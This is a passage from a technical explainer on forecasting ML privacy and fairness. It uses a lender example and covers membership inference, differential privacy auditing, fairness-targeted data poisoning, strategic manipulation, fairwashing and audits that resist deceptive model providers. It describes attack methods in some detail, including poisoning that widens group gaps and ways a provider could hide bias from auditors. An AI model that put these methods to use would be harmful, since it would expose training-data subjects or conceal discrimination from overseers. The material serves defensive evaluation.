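A real attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing who the members are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) sets it using only shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. If 1% of candidates were members, about 95% of the attack's membership claims were correct for an overfitted CIFAR-10 model. Standard methods for reducing overfitting lowered this to 67%, and starting from a pretrained model lowered it to 49%. Both changes also made the model more accurate. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. The researchers also acknowledge that a claim with even odds of being correct may still give someone a reason to investigate.

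### The ceiling that differential privacy sets

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's record can change what a training process produces. A process *M* satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

P[ *M(D)* in *S* ] ≤ e^ε × P[ *M(D′)* in *S* ] + δ

To turn this into a forecast, let *D* include the neighbour's record and *D′* leave it out. Let *S* contain every model that would lead the attacker to call the neighbour a member. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate for this record, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

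TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Swapping the two datasets and considering the models that lead the attacker to say "not a member" gives a second limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ, the stricter of the two limits gives these ceilings:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

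If the lender trains with an ε of 1, no attack can detect the neighbour's record more than 0.27% of the time without raising more false alarms. An ε of 8 does not rule out an attack that detects the record almost every time.

The ceiling applies to every record and every attacker, including one who knows all the other records. It also limits what an attacker can conclude from seeing the model. With an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, the odds that a record was in the training data can rise by a factor of at most 2.7, so a suspicion of 1% can rise to no more than about 2.7%.

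The value of δ must be far below one divided by the number of records. A process that published one of the lender's 10,000 records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, even though it would completely expose one person.

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a training method that caps each record's influence on every update and then adds random noise. The noise lowers accuracy and can also affect robustness and fairness. Retraining on the same data weakens the guarantee. If the lender retrains every month on the same borrowers with an ε of 1 each time, the simplest calculation gives a total ε of 12 against someone who saves all twelve versions. More careful accounting can sometimes give a lower total.

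### The gap between the ceiling and measured leakage

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) compared the theoretical limit on an attacker's *advantage*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, with the advantage that attacks achieved. They trained models with values of ε from 0.01 to 1,000. The limit they used, e^ε − 1, is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.69, because it is then greater than 1, the highest possible advantage.

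A simple model of CIFAR-100 came close to its normal accuracy only when ε reached about 50, even with the most favourable accounting. At an ε of 1,000, the strongest attack had an advantage of only about 0.10. The noise added for privacy explains little of this, because the attack did hardly better against the same model trained without noise. A neural network trained on the same pictures had memorised them, classifying 100% of its training pictures correctly but only 17% of new ones. Against this network, the advantage at an ε of 1,000 was 0.40. Leakage can therefore differ greatly at the same ε, so a large ε is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work.

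Part of the gap exists because the ceiling covers the most exposed record and the best possible attack, while the experiments averaged the results of three attacks over 20,000 records. Half of those records were members of the training set, and Jayaraman and Evans noted that leakage could be smaller if members were rarer. They also warned that attacks would improve. A later attack by Jayaraman and others adds noise to a record and watches how the loss changes. When Carlini and colleagues tested it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected almost no members. LiRA, on the same test, found many more members than any earlier attack.

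### The person at greatest risk

Even a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured each picture's risk separately in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time, but its average across the whole dataset was 4%.

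They illustrated the problem with a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, this raises the average detection rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. The increase is even smaller in a larger dataset, but that person still has no privacy.

Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 *canaries*, artificial records designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. Pictures with random wrong labels usually worked well, because a model can learn a wrong label only by memorising it. With these canaries, 64 models were enough to approximate the risk to the most exposed picture.

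They then re-tested five defences that had no mathematical guarantee, adapting the attack and the canaries to each. Detection rates were between two and more than fifty times as high as in tests on ordinary pictures:

- One defence trains its final model only on synthetic pictures. It looked like one of the most private on average, but the attack detected 72% of its canaries.
- Another scrambles the model's confidence scores, which limited ordinary LiRA to 2.1%. An attack that used only the predicted labels did almost three times as well, even before the researchers added canaries.
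- A third, called SELENA, learns about each picture only from models that never saw it. Mislabelled pictures were still easy to detect if the training data contained a duplicate, because the wrong label leaked through the copy. The attack found 53% of them.

DP-SGD protected records surprisingly well even when the researchers added so little noise that ε exceeded 100 million, which guarantees no meaningful privacy. The model reached 91% accuracy, and other defences with similar accuracy had detection rates at least 5.5 times as high. Small amounts of noise can therefore help a great deal in practice, but the lender would have to measure the benefit with attacks, because ε wouldn't predict it. When the researchers pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, however, it no longer gave the most exposed records reasonable protection.

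### Auditing a privacy claim

An *audit* uses an attack to find a lower limit on ε. Rearranging the first inequality gives

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Choose a canary and flip a coin to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train a model and score how strongly it suggests that the canary was there.
3. Repeat this many times, then turn the scores into guesses and count the right and wrong ones.
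4. Calculate confidence intervals for the two error rates and convert their cautious ends into a lower limit on ε.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models, 500 of them with the canary. The attack flags the canary in 200 of those 500 and in 5 of the other 500. These rates, 40% and 1%, suggest an ε of at least 3.7, but after allowing for sampling error the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 2.7, with 95% confidence. If the supplier promised an ε of 1, it has broken that promise, perhaps because of a bug. If it promised 8, the audit neither contradicts nor confirms the promise.

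*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of trials also limits what an audit can show. Even if the auditor guessed correctly about all 1,000 models, the lower limit would be only about 4.9.

Few firms can afford to train a large model 1,000 times. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke and colleagues proposed training once, after flipping a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the data. The auditor ranks the canaries by score, guesses that the highest were included and the lowest were not, and skips those in the middle. If δ is zero and ε is 1, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right, because e^ε/(1 + e^ε) is 0.73. If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

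One-run audits often give a lower limit well below the true ε. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the original method has this problem even when the algorithm simply adds normally distributed noise. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger attack to raise the lower limit by up to three times on CIFAR-10. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, got tighter limits by using the scores themselves instead of reducing them to yes-or-no guesses, as earlier methods had. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report limits that match the true ε for several private algorithms.

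Some published limits were also too high. Steinke and colleagues calculated a separate limit for each of several numbers of guesses and reported the highest limit, which overstates the evidence in the same way as running several experiments and publishing only the best result. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) repeated their experiment with 5,000 canaries and corrected for this choice. The correction lowered the limit by 34% when the true guarantee was an ε of 1, and by 13% when it was 8. The auditor in these tests had access to the inside of the training process. According to the same paper, one-run audits with access only to the finished model are not yet tight.

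An outside auditor may not be able to insert canaries. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method that does not require randomly choosing which records to include. This could allow audits of models already in use, but the auditor then has to rule out other differences between members and non-members.

### Cheaper warning signs

A developer can calculate two indicators from figures they already have. The *generalisation gap* is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. The *loss ratio* is the average loss on new data divided by the average loss on training data. This ratio also reflects how confident the model is. Jebreel and Sánchez report a strong relationship between the loss ratio and LiRA's success, and consider the generalisation gap too crude. Their results for ten kinds of model are below, with the gap calculated from their accuracy figures.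 GTSRB contains traffic signs, and Purchase-100 contains shopping records.

| Model | Accuracy gap, in points | Loss ratio | LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.3 | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitted | 4.7 | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 1.7 | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 27.5 | 10.16 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitted | 11.5 | 1.50 | 3.1% |
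| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 9.2 | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.3% |
| GTSRB, pretrained | 0.4 | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| Purchase-100, ordinary | 4.8 | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, less overfitted | 3.5 | 1.22 | 0.8% |

The loss ratio puts 37 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the right order, and the accuracy gap puts 40. On this evidence, the accuracy gap ranks models at least as well, although it is the cruder indicator. Neither reliably predicts the detection rate itself. The two models with accuracy gaps of 4.7 and 4.8 points have detection rates of 2.7% and 4.5%, and Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps whose detection rates differed by a factor of 100.

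Both indicators describe a whole model, so they can't show which borrowers are most exposed. A borrower's exposure depends on how much difference including their record makes. The lender could record each borrower's loss during training with little extra computation, and a loss that stays high for a long time and then drops might be a sign of memorisation. But a low final loss could belong to a predictable borrower or to an unusual one whom the model has memorised. To tell them apart, the lender needs to train at least a few models with different records left out. For example, it could split its data into ten parts, train ten models that each leave out a different part, and look for borrowers whose loss rises sharply when they are left out.

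The most exposed records tend to be unusual. Aerni and colleagues found that the most exposed pictures included mislabelled, ambiguous and atypical ones, such as a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. A lender might start with borrowers whose outcome contradicts everything else on their form.

Producing an exact list of the exposed records is much harder. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random choices made in training. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in total, but only 367 in all twelve runs. Ranking the pictures by risk was more reliable. Two runs' lists of the 500 most exposed pictures had 330 in common on average, though only 134 pictures appeared on all twelve lists. Most pictures that dropped off a list fell only a little below the cut-off.

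This instability also limits how well anyone can test a low-compute indicator, because an indicator that matched one run's top 500 would still miss about a third of the next run's. A lender that wants to give its most exposed borrowers extra protection should therefore choose a larger group than it thinks it needs, or combine the lists from several runs.

### Language models

If the lender fine-tunes a language model on applicants' letters, an attacker can test whether a particular letter was among them. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that the more precise attacks compare the lender's model with a *reference model* that was not trained on the letter. If both models predict the letter easily, it may simply be conventional, but if only the lender's model does, that model has probably memorised it. The paper also finds that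 the words a model predicts wrongly give more evidence of whether a text was in the training data than the words it predicts correctly.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) shows how quickly membership inference attacks are improving. On average, its new attack gave a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member 82.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the best earlier attack and only about 60% for attacks without a reference model. Results were more modest at low false-positive rates. The new attack found 19.8% of members on one dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, up from 9.4%, and 2.6% on another at 0.1%, up from 0.7%. At those rates, a lender that had tested its model with the older attacks would have underestimated the leak by a factor of two to four.

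Tests can also exaggerate leakage. Some benchmarks treat older documents as members and newer ones as non-members, so an attack can succeed by recognising when a text was written. If the lender compared last year's letters with this month's, a mention of the current interest rate would identify a letter as a non-member. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, warns of this problem. Its strongest reference is a copy of the model that is identical except that it wasn't trained on the documents in question. No real attacker has such a copy, so a developer would learn more from a test that uses one about the worst case than about a likely attack.

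### Inferring a missing field or a fact about the whole dataset

Attackers may want to learn something other than membership. In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to fill in a missing field. In *property inference*, the attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole. Differential privacy protects against these attacks to different degrees.

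| Attack | Example for the lender | What differential privacy limits |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Did this person borrow? | How often an attacker can detect any one record |
| Attribute inference | What was this borrower's income? | Only what the attacker gains because the model trained on that record |
| Property inference | Do most borrowers work for one employer? | Very little, if the property depends on many records |

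To infer a borrower's income, an attacker can try each possible value, calculate the model's loss, and choose the value whose loss is closest to the model's average training loss. Jayaraman and Evans tested this attack on the simple CIFAR-100 model, inferring randomly chosen fields because none was marked as sensitive. When they added up ε in the simplest way, the attacker's advantage was about 0.005 at ε = 10 and 0.093 at ε = 1,000.

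Differential privacy covers this case because changing one person's income changes only one record. If the guarantee is defined for adding or removing a record, replacing one counts as a removal and an addition, so the limit becomes 2ε. But an attacker may be able to guess someone's income without their record. If the model has learned that surgeons with large mortgages usually earn over £100,000, an attacker can apply that pattern to a surgeon who has never borrowed from the lender. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, since the model would have learned the same pattern without any one surgeon's record. So even with a small ε, the lender can't promise that nobody will use its model to guess an applicant's income.

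For property inference, the attacker trains shadow models on datasets with and without the property and learns to tell the two kinds of model apart. Researchers have used this approach to find out whether a speech recognition model was trained on people with a certain accent. Jayaraman and Evans point out that the attack has no general definition, because a model is supposed to learn statistical properties of its data and someone must decide which of them are secret. Differential privacy's guarantee for one record weakens when it is extended to a group. An ε of 1 for each borrower becomes an ε of 500 for a group of 500, so a lender that wants to hide its dependence on one large employer needs some other protection.

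## Predicting fairness when people manipulate the system

In the lender's test, the model decided 450 of 500 applications correctly in each group, so there was no gap in accuracy. But nobody had altered the applications in that test. A gap may appear under another measure, or after someone attacks the model, poisons its data or adapts to its rules. The lender may also hide a gap from an auditor.

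### Choosing what to forecast

Suppose the 1,000 test applicants break down as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 300 | 200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 270 | 180 |
| Would default | 200 | 300 |
| Would default, but approved | 20 | 30 |
| All approvals | 290 (58%) | 210 (42%) |

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P[ approved | A ] = P[ approved | B ]

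The lender misses this by 16 points. Some rules use the ratio of the two rates instead. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum ratio of 0.8. The lender's ratio is 0.72.

*Equalized odds* requires every group to have the same approval rate among people with the same outcome. The lender meets this exactly, approving 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default in each group.

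No useful model could meet both requirements here. If a share *b* of a group would repay, and the model approves a share *t* of them and a share *u* of the defaulters, the group's approval rate is

*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *u*

Under equalized odds, *t* and *u* are the same for both groups. Since *b* is 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the approval rates can match only if *t* equals *u*, which means the model approves defaulters at the same rate as everyone else. Equalized odds also conflicts with calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in both groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, cite a proof that a model generally can't combine calibration with equal error rates when the groups' repayment rates differ.

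*Individual fairness* requires similar decisions for similar applicants. Like the Lipschitz condition used for certificates, it limits how far two applicants' scores may differ, based on how different their details are. Someone has to decide which differences count. Two applicants with the same income and debts but different postcodes may receive different decisions only if postcode counts.

A forecaster therefore has to choose a fairness measure before predicting whether the model will be fair. The model already satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 16 points. The choice also determines what data an auditor needs. Demographic parity can be checked from the lender's decisions alone, while equalized odds also requires repayment outcomes, which nobody observes for refused applicants.

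### Equal accuracy, unequal vulnerability

The lender's first attack test overturned 270 correct decisions. Suppose 90 of them were in group A and 180 in group B. That leaves 360 correct decisions out of 500 in group A and 270 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered applications | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Accuracy under attack | 72% | 54% | 18 points |

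An audit of unaltered applications would miss this gap. If the attacks are, for example, loan applications that fraudsters make in other people's names, lenders would more often pursue members of group B for money they never borrowed.

If sampling error were the only source of uncertainty, the gap would be between about 12 and 24 points. But both accuracies under attack are upper limits, and the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true gap. Suppose a verifier certifies 260 of the correct decisions in group A and 190 in group B. Robust accuracy on these applicants is then between 52% and 72% in group A and between 38% and 54% in group B, so the true gap could be anywhere from 34 points against group B to 2 points in its favour.

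Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measured such gaps in image classifiers. For each group, they calculated the share of pictures that a model classified correctly and that lay more than a distance τ from the point where its answer would change. They compared these shares across many values of τ. They examined 151 groups in five datasets. Some groups were defined by the correct answer and others by the race or gender of the person pictured.

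Exact distances can be calculated for a simple model. On that model, two attacks identified the direction of the gap correctly for 125 of the 151 groups, and randomized smoothing did so for 101. Guessing would be right for about 75. Exact distances were not available for neural networks. The two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 comparisons there, but they may share the same errors.

The clearest racial gap was in UTKFace, a collection of face pictures from which the models had to predict age. In every model the team tested, pictures of Black people were easier to attack than others, and pictures of Asian people were harder. Attacks and smoothing both showed this pattern, which makes it more convincing. Gender made little difference in another collection of faces, so a gap for one characteristic doesn't predict a gap for another.

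A defence can also create a gap between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of pictures. The table shows the hardest class and one of the easiest.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
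|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 0% | 65.7% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 0% | 17.3% |

The ordinary model had no gap in robust accuracy between cats and cars because it failed on every attacked picture. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy for both classes, but far more for cars, and it lowered clean accuracy mostly for cats.

The same thing can happen with a single threshold. Suppose equal numbers of people repay and default. Defaulters' scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and repayers' scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest errors is −0.34, which wrongly approves 4.8% of defaulters and wrongly refuses 12.1% of repayers. If an attacker can move any score by 0.5, the best threshold rises to −0.08. On unaltered applications, this threshold wrongly approves 2.8% of defaulters and wrongly refuses 14.9% of repayers. Xu and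 colleagues proved that in settings like this, robust training always shifts errors onto the more varied class.

The "groups" in their experiments are categories of images, so the 48-point gap between cars and cats is little help in estimating any gap between groups of loan applicants. *To be Robust and to be Fair: Aligning Fairness with Robustness* (2023) comes closer to the lender's case by testing attacks on the approval ratio, using census and criminal justice records. Researchers have proposed several ways to even out robustness between classes, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) judged the results unsatisfactory.

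### Poisoning that targets the gap

An attacker who can add training records may want to harm one group without making the model less accurate. Suppose poisoning makes the lender's model refuse 60 people in group B whom it previously approved, 30 who would default and 30 who would repay. The model still decides 450 of the group's 500 cases correctly. But group B's approval rate drops from 42% to 30%, and the model now approves only 75% of the group's repayers, compared with 90% in group A.

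Solans and colleagues designed a poisoning attack to make a model less fair. It starts with real records whose outcomes the attacker has reversed, then adjusts their other fields step by step to widen the difference in how the model treats two groups on clean data. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to predict rearrest. Unfairness grew as they added more poisoned records, while the effect on accuracy was smaller. An ordinary poisoning attack, meant only to cause errors, changed the fairness measures much less. A lender that tests only ordinary poisoning could therefore underestimate the risk to fairness.

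The attacker doesn't always need access to the model. Solans and colleagues also built the poisoned records using a substitute model, and the attack still worked. But once the added records exceeded about 20% of the data, the results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Attacks designed for logistic regression also had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

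Training a model to be fair can make it more vulnerable to attack. Chang and colleagues studied an attacker who can only choose which genuine records to add, as a loan broker might by passing on some past borrowers' records and withholding others. The attacker added records equal to 10% of the clean COMPAS data. The table shows the equalized odds gap on clean test data for models that had to keep the gap on their training data within different limits.

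| Largest gap allowed in training | Test gap without attack | Test gap after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 6 points | 37 points |
| None at all | 7 points | 53 points |

The models with the strictest fairness requirement ended up the least fair. The attack put most of its records into the smallest combination of group and outcome. If only 500 of the lender's 10,000 past borrowers are group B members who defaulted, 1,000 added records would make up two-thirds of that category. These records can have little effect on an ordinary model, but a model that must equalise error rates has to fit them, even if that makes it less accurate for everyone else.

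Accuracy fell in this experiment because the attacker was trying to lower it. With 20% added, the fair models were barely more accurate than always predicting the most common outcome. The researchers had removed the hardest cases from the clean data, so the exact figures may differ on the full dataset.

In Chan and Tong's *Adversarial Bias* (2025), an older attack on logistic regression with COMPAS lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while the approval gap between men and women grew by 15.5 points and the equalized odds gap by 33.6. But the attacker had added as many records as the dataset already contained, and the same attack slightly reduced both gaps in a decision tree. Chan and Tong's own attack widened the logistic regression's approval gap by 77 points but lowered accuracy by 28 points, which a lender would surely notice. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020)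 describes an attack that lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to give up for a wider gap.

The lender's best protection is to measure fairness on records the attacker could not have influenced. A small fairness gap on the training data isn't enough, since Chang and colleagues' fair models met their fairness limits on that data even under attack. Setting aside a tenth of the data for testing doesn't help either if the attacker added records before the lender split the data.

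### When applicants respond to the rules

Applicants may change their figures without wanting to damage the model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

The problem can be modeled as a game between a lender and its applicants. The lender publishes its rule first. Each applicant then changes their figures if the change would turn a refusal into an approval and costs less than the approval is worth. The lender wants its decisions to be correct for the applicants' original figures, so it should choose a rule that anticipates these changes.

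Hardt and colleagues use a single cost function that both sides know, but costs may differ between groups. Someone with wealthy relatives, for example, can more easily borrow £5,000 for a week to raise a bank balance. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) addresses this problem.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants whose true scores are spread evenly between 525 and 775, and everyone with a true score above 650 would repay. Approval is worth £1,000 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point costs £20 in group A and £50 in group B, so it is worth paying for up to 50 extra points in group A and up to 20 in group B. The lender sees only the final scores.

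| Score required | Errors in group A | Errors in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 100 wrongly approved | 40 wrongly approved |
| 670 | 60 wrongly approved | None |
| 685 | 30 wrongly approved | 30 wrongly refused |
| 700 | None | 60 wrongly refused |

If nobody manipulated their score, a threshold of 650 would be perfectly accurate and satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. With manipulation, every threshold from 670 to 700 produces 60 errors, so a lender that only counts errors has no reason to prefer one over another. But a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer, so a lender that weighs these costs would choose 700. It would then refuse 24% of the creditworthy applicants in group B and none in group A.

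A threshold of 700 also forces 100 creditworthy applicants in group A, with true scores between 650 and 700, to spend an average of £500 to get a loan they deserved anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) is about such burdens, which arise when a decision-maker cares only about accuracy.

The lender could remove all the errors by setting the threshold at 700 for group A and 670 for group B, but the law may forbid different thresholds by group. A milder option is to change the lender's training objective. In a numerical illustration in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), this reduced both unfairness and manipulation but left the decision-maker slightly worse off.

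To forecast these effects, the lender needs to estimate each group's costs, which a test on old applications can't provide. A rough estimate may be good enough for accuracy. Hardt and colleagues' method outperformed a standard classifier on spam from a Brazilian social network, even when the cost estimates were wrong and there was only a little gaming. In the lending example, however, the unfairness comes entirely from the difference between the groups' costs, so it matters more to get that difference right.

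Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method when the cost of a change depends only on one value for the starting point and another for the end point. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are only better than their close neighbours, under a similar assumption.

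### Explanations that hide unfairness

So far the lender has wanted to know the truth about its own model, but an outside auditor has to consider that the lender may want to conceal it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that European laws increasingly require outside assessments, and lists problems researchers have already had. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation in 2020. In other cases, the data researchers had been promised was repeatedly delayed, never arrived, or contained errors.

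*Fairwashing* means using a misleading explanation to present an unfair model as fair. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one group without good reason. The bank tells a refused applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, when belonging to the favoured group would have been enough. The explanation may be true, but it hides the applicant's grounds for complaint.

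A company can do the same for a whole model. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, a program that searches simple lists of if-then rules for one that closely imitates the real model but looks fairer. The lender's model has an approval gap of 16 points. A list that agrees with it on 95% of the 1,000 decisions can differ on 50, and each difference can narrow the gap by 0.2 points, so the list could have a gap of only 6 points. At 92% agreement, it can differ on 80 decisions, which could eliminate the gap.

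Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations also work for new cases and for other models, which makes them hard to detect. They propose measuring the risk by finding the fairest and least fair explanations that still imitate the model well. If their unfairness ranges from 0 to 16 points, an auditor should ignore the explanation and examine the decisions.

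### Audits by asking questions

In the simplest audit, the auditor submits random applications and compares approval rates between groups. Estimating the gap with a 95% margin of error of five percentage points takes about 770 applications per group, or roughly 1,500 in all. A margin of one point takes about 38,000 in all. These figures apply only if the lender treats the auditor's applications like any others.

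A dishonest lender could answer the auditor's questions fairly, then switch to a model that gives the same answers but treats other applicants differently. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) therefore defines a stricter goal, *manipulation-proofness*, which requires the auditor to ask enough questions that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same approval gap. The lender then can't change the gap much by switching models unless it contradicts its earlier answers.

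The number of questions depends on which models the lender might use. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) summarises the results. If there are |H| possible models and the auditor accepts an error of ε in the gap, a random sample is large enough when its size is roughly

ln |H| / ε²

multiplied by a constant. For a million possible scoring rules and an ε of 5 points, this is about 5,500. For a neural network with a million weights of 32 bits each, it is about nine billion. Yan and Zhang also found the best possible strategy for choosing questions, which can need far fewer when the models are simple.

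No auditing strategy helps much if the model is flexible enough. Suppose there are 10,000 possible applications and the lender can set the answer to each one separately. An auditor who asks about 1,000 of them learns nothing about the other 9,000. Large models are nearly this flexible. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, even without manipulation, the minimum number of queries needed to compare several groups at once grows with the complexity of the possible models.

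An auditor can also check whether the answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies the case where the auditor knows roughly what models to expect, and the company recognises every audit question and sees them all before answering. To hide its 16-point gap, the lender could approve 80 more applicants from group B in its answers. If it picked them at random from its refusals, about 74 would be people who would default, and its accuracy on the audit cases would fall from 90% to 83%. An auditor who knew the repayment outcomes would be suspicious if they expected about 90% accuracy, but not if they accepted anything above 80%.

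Other defences make the auditor harder to recognise. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes methods that hide the audit questions in a larger set, so the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will read. This helps only if the larger set includes real applications. Otherwise the lender can answer the whole set fairly and still treat its customers differently. The paper also warns that an auditor may secretly work for the company, and that a proof that the calculation was correct doesn't show that the auditor entered the model's real answers.

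An auditor with access to the code and training data can detect some kinds of manipulation but not others. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes between editing a model's parameters by hand, which such an audit should reveal, and training many models and submitting the most convenient one. Repeating the training confirms that the submitted model is genuine but doesn't reveal the discarded ones. An auditor could check how the lender selected the model only if the lender had registered its selection procedure in advance. Testing on fresh applicants would at least expose a model that the lender chose because it happened to do well on audit data the lender already knew.

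| Audit | What it can detect | What it can miss | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random applications | A gap in the answers | Special treatment of the auditor, or a later change of model | About 1,500 for a margin of 5 points |
| Manipulation-proof questions | A gap that the lender could hide in other applications | Models the auditor didn't consider, or later answers that contradict the audit | About 5,500 times a constant for a million simple rules, and billions for a large network |
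| Comparison with prior knowledge | Implausible answers | Manipulation within the range the auditor finds plausible | None beyond the original audit |
| Hidden questions | Special treatment of the auditor | A later change of model | As for random applications, plus the decoys |
| Code and training data | Parameters edited by hand | Selection from many models | None, but needs the company's cooperation |
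| Cryptographic proof | A false calculation | Test cases unlike real applicants | None |

None of these audits, as described, would find the gap between 72% and 54% under attack. An outside auditor would have to attack the model through queries alone. At 1,000 queries per applicant, testing the lender's 1,000 cases would take a million queries. The lender could also easily recognise long runs of nearly identical applications.

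### Certificates for a changing population

An audit describes the applicants in its sample, but next year's applicants may differ. A certificate of fairness gives an upper limit on how unfair the system can be for any population within a stated distance of the present one.

The lender can work out a simple bound by hand. Its model approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups, so a group's approval rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × *b*, where *b* is the share who would repay. With shares of 60% and 40%, the approval gap is 16 points. If each share can change by up to five points, the shares differ by at most 30 points and the approval gap is at most 24. This bound holds as long as the model still approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters. Strategic applicants break that condition because they change their figures without changing their group or ability to repay.

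*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) allows more general changes. It divides the population by group and outcome, measures the average and variance of the model's loss in each part, and calculates an upper limit on the overall loss. The limit covers populations within a distance ρ of the original in which each outcome is equally common in every group. It therefore shows how high the model's loss could be if repayment rates were equal across groups, but it doesn't limit the approval gap among the lender's actual applicants.

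The distance compares the shares *p* and *q* of each kind of applicant in the two populations:

ρ² = 1 − Σ √(*p* × *q*)

Because 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the nearest population with equal repayment rates is about 0.07 away, so a certificate for a smaller ρ would cover no populations. If a share *a* of applicants change their figures in any way, the population moves a distance of at most √*a*, or 0.14 if 2% of them do so. In the example with a threshold of 700, 140 of the 1,000 applicants raised their scores, so the lender would need a ρ of up to 0.37 to be sure of covering the change. A larger ρ gives a weaker limit, and the lender has to choose ρ before knowing how many people will respond to the rule.

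## Whether robustness, privacy and fairness can be forecast together

Suppose the lender forecasts its model's robustness, privacy and fairness, and finds the robustness forecast unacceptable. It retrains the model on attacked applications to make it more robust. The privacy and fairness forecasts now describe a model the lender no longer uses. The new model may leak more about past borrowers or treat the two groups less equally, and the old tests can't show whether it does.

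### Adversarial training and membership inference

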